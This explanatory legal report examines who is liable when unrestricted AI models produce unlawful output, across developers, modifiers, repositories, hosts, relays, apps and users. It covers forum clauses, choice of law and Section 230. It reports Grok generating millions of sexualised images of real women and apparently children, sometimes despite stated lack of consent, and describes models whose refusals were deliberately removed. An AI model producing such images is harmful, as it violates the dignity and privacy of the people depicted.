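# Who is legally responsible for the output of unrestricted AI models: developers, hosts, relays, apps and users

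## The services between an unrestricted model and its user

An unrestricted model is an AI model that rarely or never refuses a request, because someone removed its refusals, its maker never trained it to refuse, or the company running it switched refusals off. Vendors often sell such models as "uncensored". Most people use one through an app, which relies on other parties: a company that runs the model on its machines, perhaps a reseller, a site that stores the model's files, and whoever trained and altered it. When the model produces something unlawful, such as a fake nude of a real woman or a false accusation of a crime, somebody has to work out which of them is legally responsible.

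The law on this is unsettled. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of the research on AI risk, call it unclear who should be accountable when people modify freely downloadable models for harmful purposes. Nine months later Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still treated it as an open question. (Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models.)

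### Weights, APIs and refusals

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the output improves. After training, the weights determine what the model produces from a given input, or prompt. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's help and without the developer knowing.

A developer who wants others to use a model can keep the weights on its own machines and offer an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to a model that someone else runs. The developer can then log requests, filter them and close accounts. Alternatively, the developer can make the model "open-weight" by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A site can later delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved or uploaded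 elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones.

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer, writes in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that testers try to provoke harmful answers, and the developer then trains the model to refuse such requests. This training changes the model's weights. Many services also add filters, which are separate programs that check the prompt or the output. Because filters are not part of the weights, whoever runs the model can leave them off.

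A model can reach the public without restrictions in different ways. Its developer may never have trained it to refuse requests. Someone may have altered its published weights until it stopped refusing. Or the operator may have written permissive standing instructions, which the model receives with each user's request. A lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, is based partly on instructions of this kind. (The company became SpaceXAI in July 2026 and later SpaceX Super Intelligence.) *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the plaintiff cites xAI's own published text, under which Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" beyond what a separate policy section covered.

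### Who can see, change and stop what

The people who remove refusals from models are mostly different from those who redistribute the results. Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched one large repository (a site that stores weights and lets people download them) for models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. They counted 3,471 originals whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. Uploaders had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, and only 24% of the people who modified models also redistributed any. Three accounts produced 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from the site, but copies of its files still circulate.

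These totals are rough because an AI classifier did the sorting and no human checked its accuracy. The team's survey of 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend such models has the same limitation. It classed a quarter of the projects as openly malicious. The rest could serve lawful or unlawful ends, which makes it hard to infer a guilty purpose from the absence of refusals alone.

Other businesses usually operate between the repository and the user. An inference host runs the model on its own or rented machines and returns the output. A relay passes requests to a model that another company runs and passes the answers back, with or without that company's permission. The app is the product the user sees. The table shows what each business can normally see and do technically, though a particular company may have given up some of these powers by contract or may choose not to look.

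| Role | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own training data and tests; almost nothing of the use once the weights are public | The training, the refusals, the licence, the next version | Publication, before it happens |
| Modifier (the developer of the altered version) | The alteration and its effect | The weights, the description that goes with them | Its own upload, but not other people's copies |
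| Repository | Files, descriptions, uploaders' accounts, download counts, complaints | Labels, search results, conditions for download | Downloads from its own site |
| Inference host | Prompts and outputs on its machines, its direct customers | The choice of model, standing instructions, filters | A request, a customer, the whole model on its service |
| Relay | Traffic passing through, its own customers | Routing, filters, which models it resells | A request or a customer |
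| App | The user's account and payments, prompts, outputs, complaints | The interface, age checks, filters, choice of supplier | A user, a feature |
| User | The prompt, the source photograph, often whether the person in it agreed | The prompt | The making and sharing of the output |

The developer knows the model best but cannot see how it is used. Tse and colleagues therefore assign the main remaining controls, identity checks on customers and monitoring of use, to the platforms that distribute weights and the businesses that deploy them. The repository's control is less precise because it never sees prompts. The inference host is the first service in the chain that can see them, but if a relay sends thousands of people's requests through one account, the host may have trouble identifying a single abuser. A user who downloads the weights and runs them at home uses no host, relay or app,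 so nobody else can monitor the use.

One company can also fill several roles. Garcia and colleagues examined a commercial service that commissioned an unrestricted model from a modifier and then sold access to it through its own API. Courts will have to assign responsibility based on what a company did, whatever it calls itself.

### Some legal terms

The same image can lead to a civil case, a criminal case and action by a regulator. In a civil case, a victim sues for money or for an order that the defendant do or stop doing something. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes. It must meet a higher standard of proof and usually has to show a guilty state of mind, and the penalties include prison. Regulators can investigate a company and fine it without a criminal trial.

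Direct liability is responsibility for one's own act. A user who makes a sexual image of a neighbour and posts it has acted directly. It is harder to say whether the company whose machines generated the image also "made" it or only supplied a tool, and a good deal of money depends on the answer. Secondary liability is responsibility for another person's wrong, because one induced, assisted or profited from it. It requires proof of that wrong, and often of what the defendant knew.

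Henderson thought in 2023 that suits against the makers and hosts of general-purpose models would run into trouble on these points. It is difficult to prove that a company knew of a particular harmful use. The company can also argue that the user got around its safeguards, by elaborate prompting or further training, and so broke the causal link between the product and the harm. That argument is much more plausible from a developer whose model was stripped of its refusals by a stranger than from a host that advertises a model with no refusals, since the host has no safeguard for the user to get around.

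Intermediary immunities protect a service from liability for information that someone else supplied, even when a claim might otherwise succeed. In the United States the main one is Section 230, a 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that another person provided. The European Union's hosting exemption is conditional. A service that stores users' information is not liable for it unless the service knows of the illegality and fails to act. Lawmakers wrote both rules with people's uploads in mind. The rules fit a model's output less well, because the model generates the picture from a sentence the user supplies.

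Finally, contracts set out what the parties owe one another. A host can forbid its customers to make sexual images of real people and require a relay to reimburse it if someone sues. These terms can determine which company ends up paying, but they do not bind prosecutors, and they cannot take away the claim of a woman shown in an image, because she never agreed to them.

### The Grok images of December 2025 and January 2026

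Most of the current litigation over AI-made sexual images stems from events over a few weeks on X, the social network that xAI owned. In 2025 xAI had launched an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Fortune, 2026). In late December 2025 Grok's public account on X began granting large numbers of requests to alter photographs that other people had posted. Users asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

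The most quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reprints its count of 12,995 sexualised images (65% of the sample), 101 of which (0.5% of the sample) probably showed children. Scaled up to all the images, that gives 3,002,712 sexualised images, 23,338 of them appearing to show children.

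Sampling error is trivial for the larger number but matters for the smaller one, which rests on only 101 cases. Chance alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before any mistakes by the classifier. The definition is a bigger problem. An image counted as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes the Center's caution that it had not examined the prompts or the original photographs or determined consent. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, an unknown share of which broke a law somewhere. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which treats the middle of the range as a minimum and the apparent age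 of the people shown as a legal finding.

The Times made a narrower count. Its reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to identify women and one to identify sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately conservative estimate was that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The two counts differ by more than a million, but both indicate that this happened on an enormous scale.

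On 8 January, X limited image generation on its platform to paying users, and the next week it barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported findings that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. Lawsuits followed in several countries. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, estimated in its stock-market filing that the legal risks tied to Grok exceeded €460 million.

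In one respect, it is easy to decide who is responsible in this episode, because nearly every power in the table sat within one corporate group. xAI trained the model, ran it and offered it to the public, and its own social network displayed the output. Even so, choosing the defendant takes some care. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the British regulator's case, which is against the company that provides X.

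### An example with a longer chain

Suppose instead that strangers fill the roles. A developer publishes the weights of a model that can produce pictures and text. Someone else removes the refusals and uploads the altered version to a repository. An inference host with an annual turnover of €20 million downloads and runs it. A relay resells access to the host's service, and an app buys that access from the relay and sells it to the public.

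One user of the app makes 80 sexual images of real women who live in Minnesota and Germany and never consented. The user also has the model write a text that falsely accuses one of the women of a crime.

The user is the obvious wrongdoer but may well be anonymous, abroad or penniless, so the women's lawyers will consider claims against companies further up the supply chain. The 80 images raise the law on sexual imagery and privacy, while the text raises defamation law, and a company could escape one claim and lose the other. The two places of residence bring in both American and European law. The host's size matters because many regulators tie their fines to revenue, though this does not always favour a small company. Ofcom, for instance, can fine a service under Britain's Online Safety Act up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ten per cent of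 this host's turnover is at most €2 million, so if the Act applied to the host, the maximum fine would be £18 million.

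## Deciding which court and which country's law apply

Suppose the host in the example is a Dutch company renting servers in Virginia, and the relay is a Texas company. The app belongs to a company registered in the Seychelles whose owners nobody has identified. The user lives in England, and the women, as before, live in Minnesota and Germany.

Their lawyers have to find out which court can hear a claim, whose law it will apply, and whether anyone can enforce the judgment. Answering one of these questions often doesn't settle the others. A Texas judge can decide a case under New York law. A German court can apply German law and rule for the woman, but she may still collect nothing because the defendant has no assets in Europe.

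### Where the women can sue

An American court needs power over each defendant, which lawyers call personal jurisdiction. A company can be sued on any claim in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. In any other state, the claim must arise from or relate to something the company itself did there. The Supreme Court held in Walden v. Fiore (2014) that the plaintiff cannot be the only link between the defendant and the state.

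The Dutch host is therefore difficult to sue in Minnesota, because it dealt with a relay in Texas and a stranger in England chose the photographs. The app is a more promising defendant if it sells subscriptions in Minnesota, though the women would have to connect those sales with images that an English customer made. They can sue the relay in Texas without this difficulty. For claims under federal statutes, if no single state's courts have power over a foreign company, the plaintiff can rely on the company's dealings with the whole country. The host's Texas customer and Virginia servers would both count.

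The German women can sue the host more easily. EU jurisdiction rules let them sue a Dutch company in the Netherlands or in the place where the harm occurred. In eDate Advertising (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person whose personality rights are violated online can claim for all the damage where she has the centre of her interests, usually where she lives. Those rules mostly cover defendants based in the EU, so a German court would use Germany's own jurisdiction rules for the Seychelles company and the English user.

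The location of the servers matters more for enforcement than for deciding which court should hear a case. A court has power over equipment and records within its territory, but a rented server in Virginia gives an American court little reason to hear a German woman's complaint about an English user.

### Forum clauses in the Grok suits

A forum clause is a contract term that names the court where the parties must sue. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Forum Selection Clauses*, a party can use one to bring an opponent before a court that would otherwise lack power over that opponent, or to end a suit filed elsewhere. Federal courts enforce a valid clause in all but exceptional cases, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi restated in a dispute over a tax form. The parties therefore mostly argue about whether the plaintiff agreed to the clause and whether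 it covers the claim.

Since November 2024, X's terms have directed lawsuits to the federal court for the Northern District of Texas or the state courts of Tarrant County. Transnational Litigation Blog's *X Has a New Forum Selection Clause* (2024) points out that X's headquarters, in Bastrop, is in a different federal district and over 200 miles from the Tarrant County seat. Nolan (2026) reports in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex, is taking* that Republican presidents appointed 10 of the Northern District's 11 active judges. In KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, the law professor Eric Goldman called the choice "a form of judge shopping". The Transnational Litigation Blog post still concludes that judges elsewhere should enforce the clause if X can offer any plausible reason for it. It argues that it would be deeply corrosive for American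 judges to refuse to send cases to other American judges because they think them biased.

#### St. Clair in New York and Texas

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026 over sexual images that Grok made of her. xAI moved the case to federal court and also sued her in Texas, claiming that she had broken her user agreement by suing in New York. Baldocchi describes these events in *Defective by Design?*.

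St. Clair argued that the contract was irrelevant because she was suing over images that other people had made with Grok, which they could have made even if she had never used it. xAI replied that she had used it, citing her messages asking Grok to take the pictures down. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* (Belanger, 2026) reports that an X employee swore that these requests, one of which read "REMOVE IT!!!", amounted to accepting xAI's terms. St. Clair alleged that asking Grok was the only way to get images removed quickly, and her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, called this duress. xAI had also updated its terms the day after St. Clair told the company that she intended to sue.

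Federal courts in New York use a four-step test for forum clauses, which Transnational Litigation Blog's *SDNY Enforces Swiss Forum Selection Clause* recommends to the rest of the country. The court checks whether the party had reasonable notice of the clause, whether the clause is mandatory, whether it covers these claims and parties, and whether enforcing it would be unreasonable or unjust. Goldberg's duress argument falls under the last step, where plaintiffs face a heavy burden. The point about other people's conduct falls under the third step and seems stronger, but courts disagree about which claims a clause covers. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Forum Selection Clauses*, some hold that a generally worded clause never covers claims outside the contract, while others include those that arise from the same facts as a contract claim.

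In January, the New York judge asked why the case should not go to Texas, as Mealey's reported in *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). On 23 June, the judge enforced the clause against St. Clair. A California judge who later reviewed the decision noted that she had conceded seeing the terms, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026). St. Clair asked the federal appeals court to intervene. In July, the New York judge refused to delay the transfer in the meantime, finding that she had not shown she was likely to succeed, as Mealey's reported in *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

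xAI's own suit against her went to Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas. In April she asked O'Connor to throw it out as "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). xAI asked in August to keep it alive, as reported in Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. With the transfer won, the suit's main remaining use is presumably to make her pay for having filed in the wrong place. Coyle and Monestier, in *Limits on Damages for Breach of a Forum Selection Clause*, favour such damages as a rule, because otherwise plaintiffs could ignore these clauses at no cost. But they would make an exception for consumer contracts. St. Clair's agreement looks like one, though xAI could answer that she had earned advertising money from her X account.

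#### The California class action

A woman suing as Jane Doe filed the complaint in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026) on 23 January in the federal court in San José, California. The case now has four pseudonymous plaintiffs, three of whom used X. The fourth, South Carolina Roe, says that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. No one alleges that she is an X user, and the images never appeared on X.

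xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to send the case to Texas, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. It argued that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of updated terms and had kept using their accounts through June, which the terms treat as consent. It added that three judges of the same court had already enforced X's clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had never specified which plaintiff saw which. They also objected that the company had revised the terms in the middle of the lawsuit. One plaintiff had opened his account in March 2009, under terms with no clause binding users to later changes. KQED reports both sides.

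On 28 September Pitts refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The decision could equally rest on any of several of the plaintiffs' arguments, so it does not establish that "Got it" buttons bind no one. Operators also cannot assume that the decision protects only people like Roe, since the X users' claims stayed in California too.

#### Why some users escape the clause

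The fullest reasoning comes from Austin Skaggs's lawsuit against xAI, which is about allegedly passing Grok users' queries to outside companies, not about Grok's output. On 13 August 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman, also in San José, refused to send the case to Texas. Under California contract law, a person can accept terms without seeing them if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice and the person did something that clearly showed agreement.

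Freeman accepted that someone who opens an optional account and uses it for months should expect some terms to apply, but objected to how the sign-up screen presented them. According to PPC Land, the notice was at the very bottom, below four sign-up buttons and a line for existing users, in grey text on black with white links. A user who had picked a button had no reason to read on. xAI also relied on a notice on the chat page, which it said was "directly beneath the query box". Freeman called that "patently untrue", because the box was near the top and the notice was at the bottom.

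Freeman also explained why xAI and X had won four earlier cases. In two, including St. Clair's, the plaintiffs admitted seeing the terms. In the third, the links were blue and appeared between the buttons. In the fourth, X had shown a banner for a month and the press had covered the change. In October a second judge adopted the same reasoning about the sign-up screen and refused to send a subscriber's dispute to private arbitration, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026).

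Arguments about inconvenience are much less successful. A California judge transferred the software company Eliza Labs's case to Texas because the company had not shown "grave inconvenience", according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). Public policy arguments can help, but they help some plaintiffs more than others. The subscription site OnlyFans could not force California residents into English courts, because that would have cut back their right to bring class actions. Three plaintiffs from outside California were less successful in the same case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California* (2025).

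The women in the example never used the app, so its forum clause should not bind them. If one of them opened an account to complain about the images, she could weaken her argument against the clause, if a court accepted the argument xAI made about St. Clair's messages. The forum clauses in the contracts between the host, relay and app bind those companies, so their dispute over who pays may go to a different court from the women's claims.

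### Whose law the court applies

A court that can hear a claim does not always apply its own law. American judges start from the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit, and in privacy and defamation cases these rules often point to the law of the place where the victim lives. When one federal court transfers a case to another, the new court normally keeps using the first state's choice-of-law rules. The Supreme Court made an exception in Atlantic Marine (2013) for plaintiffs who sued in breach of a valid forum clause. The Texas court will therefore use Texas's choice-of-law rules in St. Clair's case, not New York's. It may still conclude that New York law governs her claims, but that is less certain.

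In Europe, the law of the country where the damage occurs usually governs civil wrongs. But the EU regulation that sets this rule excludes privacy and defamation, so each country applies its own rule to them. Germany applies the law of the place where the wrongdoer acted by default, but lets the victim choose, early in the case, the law of the place where the harm occurred. That choice is valuable to a German woman suing the Dutch host, because the place where the wrongdoer acted could be the Netherlands, Virginia or England.

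A company could therefore be liable to one woman and not to another for the same kind of picture.

### Statutes that reach foreign services

In a regulatory statute, the legislature specifies which foreign companies are covered, and the regulator or court applies that test.

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers companies that place an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established, and businesses in the EU that use AI systems professionally. It also covers companies outside the EU when people use the system's output in the EU. The Act covers the app if it sells to people in Germany. If the app sells only in Britain, and the English user posts an image of a German woman on a site that Germans read, it is unclear whether anyone has "used" the output in the EU. The Act's preamble gives the very different example of an EU business that sends work abroad and takes back the results. The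 Act's wording could cover the image, but a regulator would be taking a risk in relying on it alone.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, applies based on where a service's users are. It covers a foreign service with a substantial connection to the EU, either because it has a significant number of users there relative to population or because it targets one or more member states. Signs of targeting include a local language or currency, local advertising, and a place in a national app store. A website does not qualify merely because Europeans can open it. Where victims live does not matter, so a service with no users in the EU can produce images of German women without being covered by the Act.

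Britain's Online Safety Act covers services that have many UK users or target the UK market. It also covers services that people in the UK can use if there is a material risk of significant harm to people there. British data protection law can also apply to foreign companies. Asato, a member of Parliament, is suing xAI under that law and wants the court to order the company to delete every copy of certain images and stop Grok from generating pictures of her, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026).

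Minnesota's ban on nudification services took effect on 1 August 2026, and xAI failed to block it, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports. Its jurisdiction clause lets Minnesota courts hear a case if either party lives in the state. As written, that covers a Minnesota woman's claim against a Dutch host used by an Englishman. But a state legislature cannot override the constitutional limit in Walden, and the clause alone satisfies that limit only when the defendant lives in Minnesota. Against any other defendant, the plaintiff will need evidence of Minnesota customers, advertising or payments.

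### Blocking users by country

A service that wants to stay out of a country's reach can block users whose internet addresses appear to be there. This has some legal value because it removes customers and much of the evidence that the service targets the country. A company that blocks German users, takes no German payments and runs no German advertising has a good argument under the Digital Services Act. Its argument under Article 2 of the AI Act is weaker, because its output can still reach Germany.

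The block screens users by location, so even if the app shuts out all of Minnesota, the Englishman can still upload a photograph of a woman who lives there. The block also doesn't cancel liability for images the service has already made. In a long chain, the company doing the blocking may not be able to tell where users are. The Dutch host receives every request from the relay's machines in Texas, so if the host filters by internet address, every user will appear to be in Texas. The app has to do the screening, and the host has to require it by contract and check that it happens.

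Blocking by jurisdiction also has to work. After the January scandal, xAI announced that it would block content this way, but Baldocchi reports that the Associated Press could still produce nonconsensual images from a free X account in California. A company that announces a block but leaves many gaps in it shows that it knew the country's law was a problem.

### Collecting from an offshore or anonymous operator

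A judgment is of little use if it can't be enforced where the defendant has assets. A German judgment against the Dutch host is enforceable in the Netherlands almost automatically. No treaty requires Dutch courts to enforce an American judgment, so a woman from Minnesota may have to argue much of her case again there. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does or the defendant would have lost under American law anyway. A German woman who wins against the Texas relay over the false accusation could therefore be unable to enforce her judgment in Texas. American courts also traditionally refuse to collect other countries' penalties, including regulators' fines.

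A company is much easier to pressure where it does business. In March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered daily fines over Grok's image generation, as PPC Land notes. xAI has European revenue to protect, but the Seychelles company may have none that anyone can find, so threatening it with fines is probably pointless.

Lawyers then turn to the app's suppliers. Plaintiffs in the United States can sue an unnamed defendant and demand records from companies that know more about the defendant, such as payment processors. American courts can also order people within their districts to provide evidence for a foreign case, so a German woman could seek the Texas relay's customer records for use in Germany. If the app's web address ends in .com, an American court can order the registry in Virginia to disable or transfer it, wherever the owner lives. Microsoft obtained a seizure of this kind against a service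 that resold access to AI models. In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment and advertising companies stop serving a site, or to make internet providers block it. Losing payment services or hosting does more damage to an app than address seizures and blocks, which tend to stop casual customers better than determined ones because operators can register new addresses and users can disguise their location.

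In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, some of them abroad and others unidentified. By June 2025, one company had settled for $100,000, and ten of the sites were offline or unreachable from California. A site that only blocks California can still make images of Californians. The forum Mr. Deepfakes closed for good after a supplier withdrew and the operators lost their data. It had carried 43,000 sexual videos depicting about 3,800 people, according to Belanger.

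Cutting off the Seychelles app would stop only that app, because the relay could sign up another the next day and the altered weights would still be on the repository. Of the companies that handled the user's requests, the Dutch host is probably the German women's best target. It has a known address and €20 million in turnover, and Dutch courts will enforce a German judgment against it.

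## Deciding whether Section 230 protects the service

Once the women have a court that can hear their case, the companies in the chain will try to end it early. In the United States, they will usually start with Section 230, the 1996 statute on information provided by someone else.

As of August 2026, courts had not settled whether Section 230 covers the output of generative AI, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

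### The statute and its exceptions

The key sentence in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* bars courts from treating any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider".

Courts break this sentence into three requirements, which a federal appeals court restated in the Second Circuit's *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). The defendant has to provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim has to be based on information from another content provider, and the claim has to treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information. (Each regional appeals court, or circuit, covers a group of states. The Second includes New York, the Third Pennsylvania, the Fifth Texas and the Ninth California.)

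Nearly every business in the chain provides an interactive computer service, because the term covers anything that gives several users access to a server. The term also includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or forward, reorganise or translate it.

Most disputes are about the word "another" in the phrase "another information content provider". An information content provider is any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Because of the words "in part", one picture can have several providers, so a host that helped create it can't claim protection just because the user did too.

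The court must also consider what the plaintiff accuses the company of. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), a case about social media addiction, the Ninth Circuit repeated its usual test, under which Section 230 bars a claim if the underlying duty would require the company to monitor other people's content. A claim about the company's own product design can survive. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same court let parents sue Snapchat's owner over a filter that displayed the user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. Plaintiffs therefore tend to describe a model as a defective product.

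Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking, which allows some civil claims by victims and some state prosecutions. Otherwise, the statute overrides any state law inconsistent with it, including state criminal law. Section 230 would therefore not protect the host from a federal charge of producing sexual images of children. Minnesota's attorney general would have to account for it, and the state's ban on nudification services has a clause preserving it.

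Two of these exceptions are narrower than they look. The exception for criminal law may not help a private plaintiff who sues under a federal criminal statute. In Amy v. Apple (2025), two people sued Apple under such statutes because other people had stored images of their childhood abuse on its servers. The judge still saw Section 230 as an obstacle to their claims, according to Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*. The intellectual property exception covers only federal law in the Ninth Circuit, a reading that Goldman says has little acceptance elsewhere. The Third Circuit also applies the exception to state law. Section 230 can therefore block a state-law claim over the commercial exploitation of a woman's likeness in San José but not in Philadelphia.

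None of Section 230's exceptions mentions AI. In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed excluding generative AI from the statute altogether (Brown, 2026, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). That would have settled whether Section 230 protects generative AI services, but the exceptions were the same as in 2018 when the Ninth Circuit reviewed them on 10 August 2026.

### When a service becomes a co-author

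Services constantly crop their users' content, rank it and put logos next to it. If any of this made them co-authors, Section 230 would protect almost no service. Courts therefore ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Merely displaying unlawful content isn't enough.

In Roommates.com (2008), for example, a housing site made its users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then sorted listings by the answers. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the site for this allegedly discriminatory content, because the site had helped to develop it. But the court held that the site was protected for what users wrote in an open comment box, because it had not asked for anything discriminatory there.

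In Accusearch (2009), the Tenth Circuit denied Section 230 protection to a company that paid researchers to obtain confidential phone records and then sold them. The company had not written the records, but it lost protection because it had solicited the specific content that was unlawful. The Second Circuit took a similar view of LeadClick, an advertising network that recruited marketers who used fake news sites, paid them, and advised them on edits.

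These cases all involve companies that helped develop someone else's content. The question is simpler when a company creates the unlawful content itself, because the company is then a content provider. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, point out this difference between a "creator" and a material contributor, and much of the argument about AI is over which of the two a model's operator is.

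### Whose content is the output?

Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, told the Washington Post in 2023 that it protects a service only if the service had no part in creating the content. When ChatGPT produces something illegal, he said, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted in Brown). Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote the law with Cox, agrees. Justice Neil Gorsuch seemed to lean the same way during the Supreme Court's hearing in Gonzalez v. Google that year, when he said that AI-written poetry or polemics go beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content and would not be protected.

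None of this binds a court. Judges give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades after passing it, and Gorsuch asked counsel to assume the point about AI in order to set up a question about recommendations. The better argument rests on the statute's text. The picture did not exist until the host's machines generated it, so the host seems to be responsible for its creation at least "in part".

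A host would struggle to argue that the model is the other provider, because the definition requires a "person or entity" and a file of weights fits neither term well. The law professor Eugene Volokh also points out that immunity for a libel invented by a model would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". Section 230 normally leaves the victim able to sue the person who wrote the post. Companies sometimes argue instead that a model only rearranges text that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reports Volokh's response that human speech rearranges words too, and that this doesn't excuse people who assemble them into a libel.

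The opposing argument is based on the user's role. In the example, the user chose the women, found their photographs and asked for nudity, and the host's software handled the request as it would have handled any other. Congress plainly expected protected services to process content as well as store it, since the definition covers software that digests, reorganises and translates content. Courts have also protected automated processing that changed the impression a text gives. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), the Sixth Circuit protected Google after its search results ran together fragments of two legal cases, making a man appear to have been involved in a case about indecency with a child.

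Some experts who reject immunity for most output still see merit in this. The law professor Jess Miers thinks AI companies at least partly create the output and so fall outside Section 230. But she told Brown that it is hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately gets around them. She expects that Congress will eventually have to write a new immunity for mixed authorship. Eric Goldman has suggested that courts could end up treating the model and the user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent.

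The tool argument is strong when the unlawful part comes from the user. If someone types a libel in German and asks for an English translation, the accusation is the user's, and the statute mentions translation by name. The argument is much weaker for the 80 images, because the photographs showed the women clothed and the model supplied the nudity that makes the pictures unlawful. A host that advertises a model with no refusals also can't use Miers's point about safeguards.

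Whether Section 230 protects the host from a claim over the false accusation may depend on what the user typed. The host has a reasonable defence if the user wrote the accusation and the model only improved the prose. That defence is weaker if the model added a date, a victim and an arrest, because those details came from the host's machines. The woman's lawyers will need the prompt to find out which happened, and the host may be the only company that kept it.

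### How courts have ruled so far

Most of the decisions on generated content come from one federal trial court, the Northern District of California, and concern advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

In Forrest v. Meta, an Australian mining magnate sued over ads in which scammers impersonated him to sell fake cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's tools largely determined what the finished ads looked like. On 17 June 2024, Judge Pitts refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 at that stage because the parties disagreed about what Meta's tools had done. Judge Pitts is now in charge of the California class action over Grok.

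Bouck v. Meta went further. Victims of a scam involving a Chinese penny stock alleged that the scammers had made their ads with three Meta tools, including one that generated new text and images. Meta answered that its tools were neutral and that the scammers provided the offending content. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed on 24 March 2026. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), which reprints much of the decision, he relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist. When the journalist asked the tool for an ad about making 10% a week, it produced new lines about living paycheck to paycheck and a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would never have written this without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

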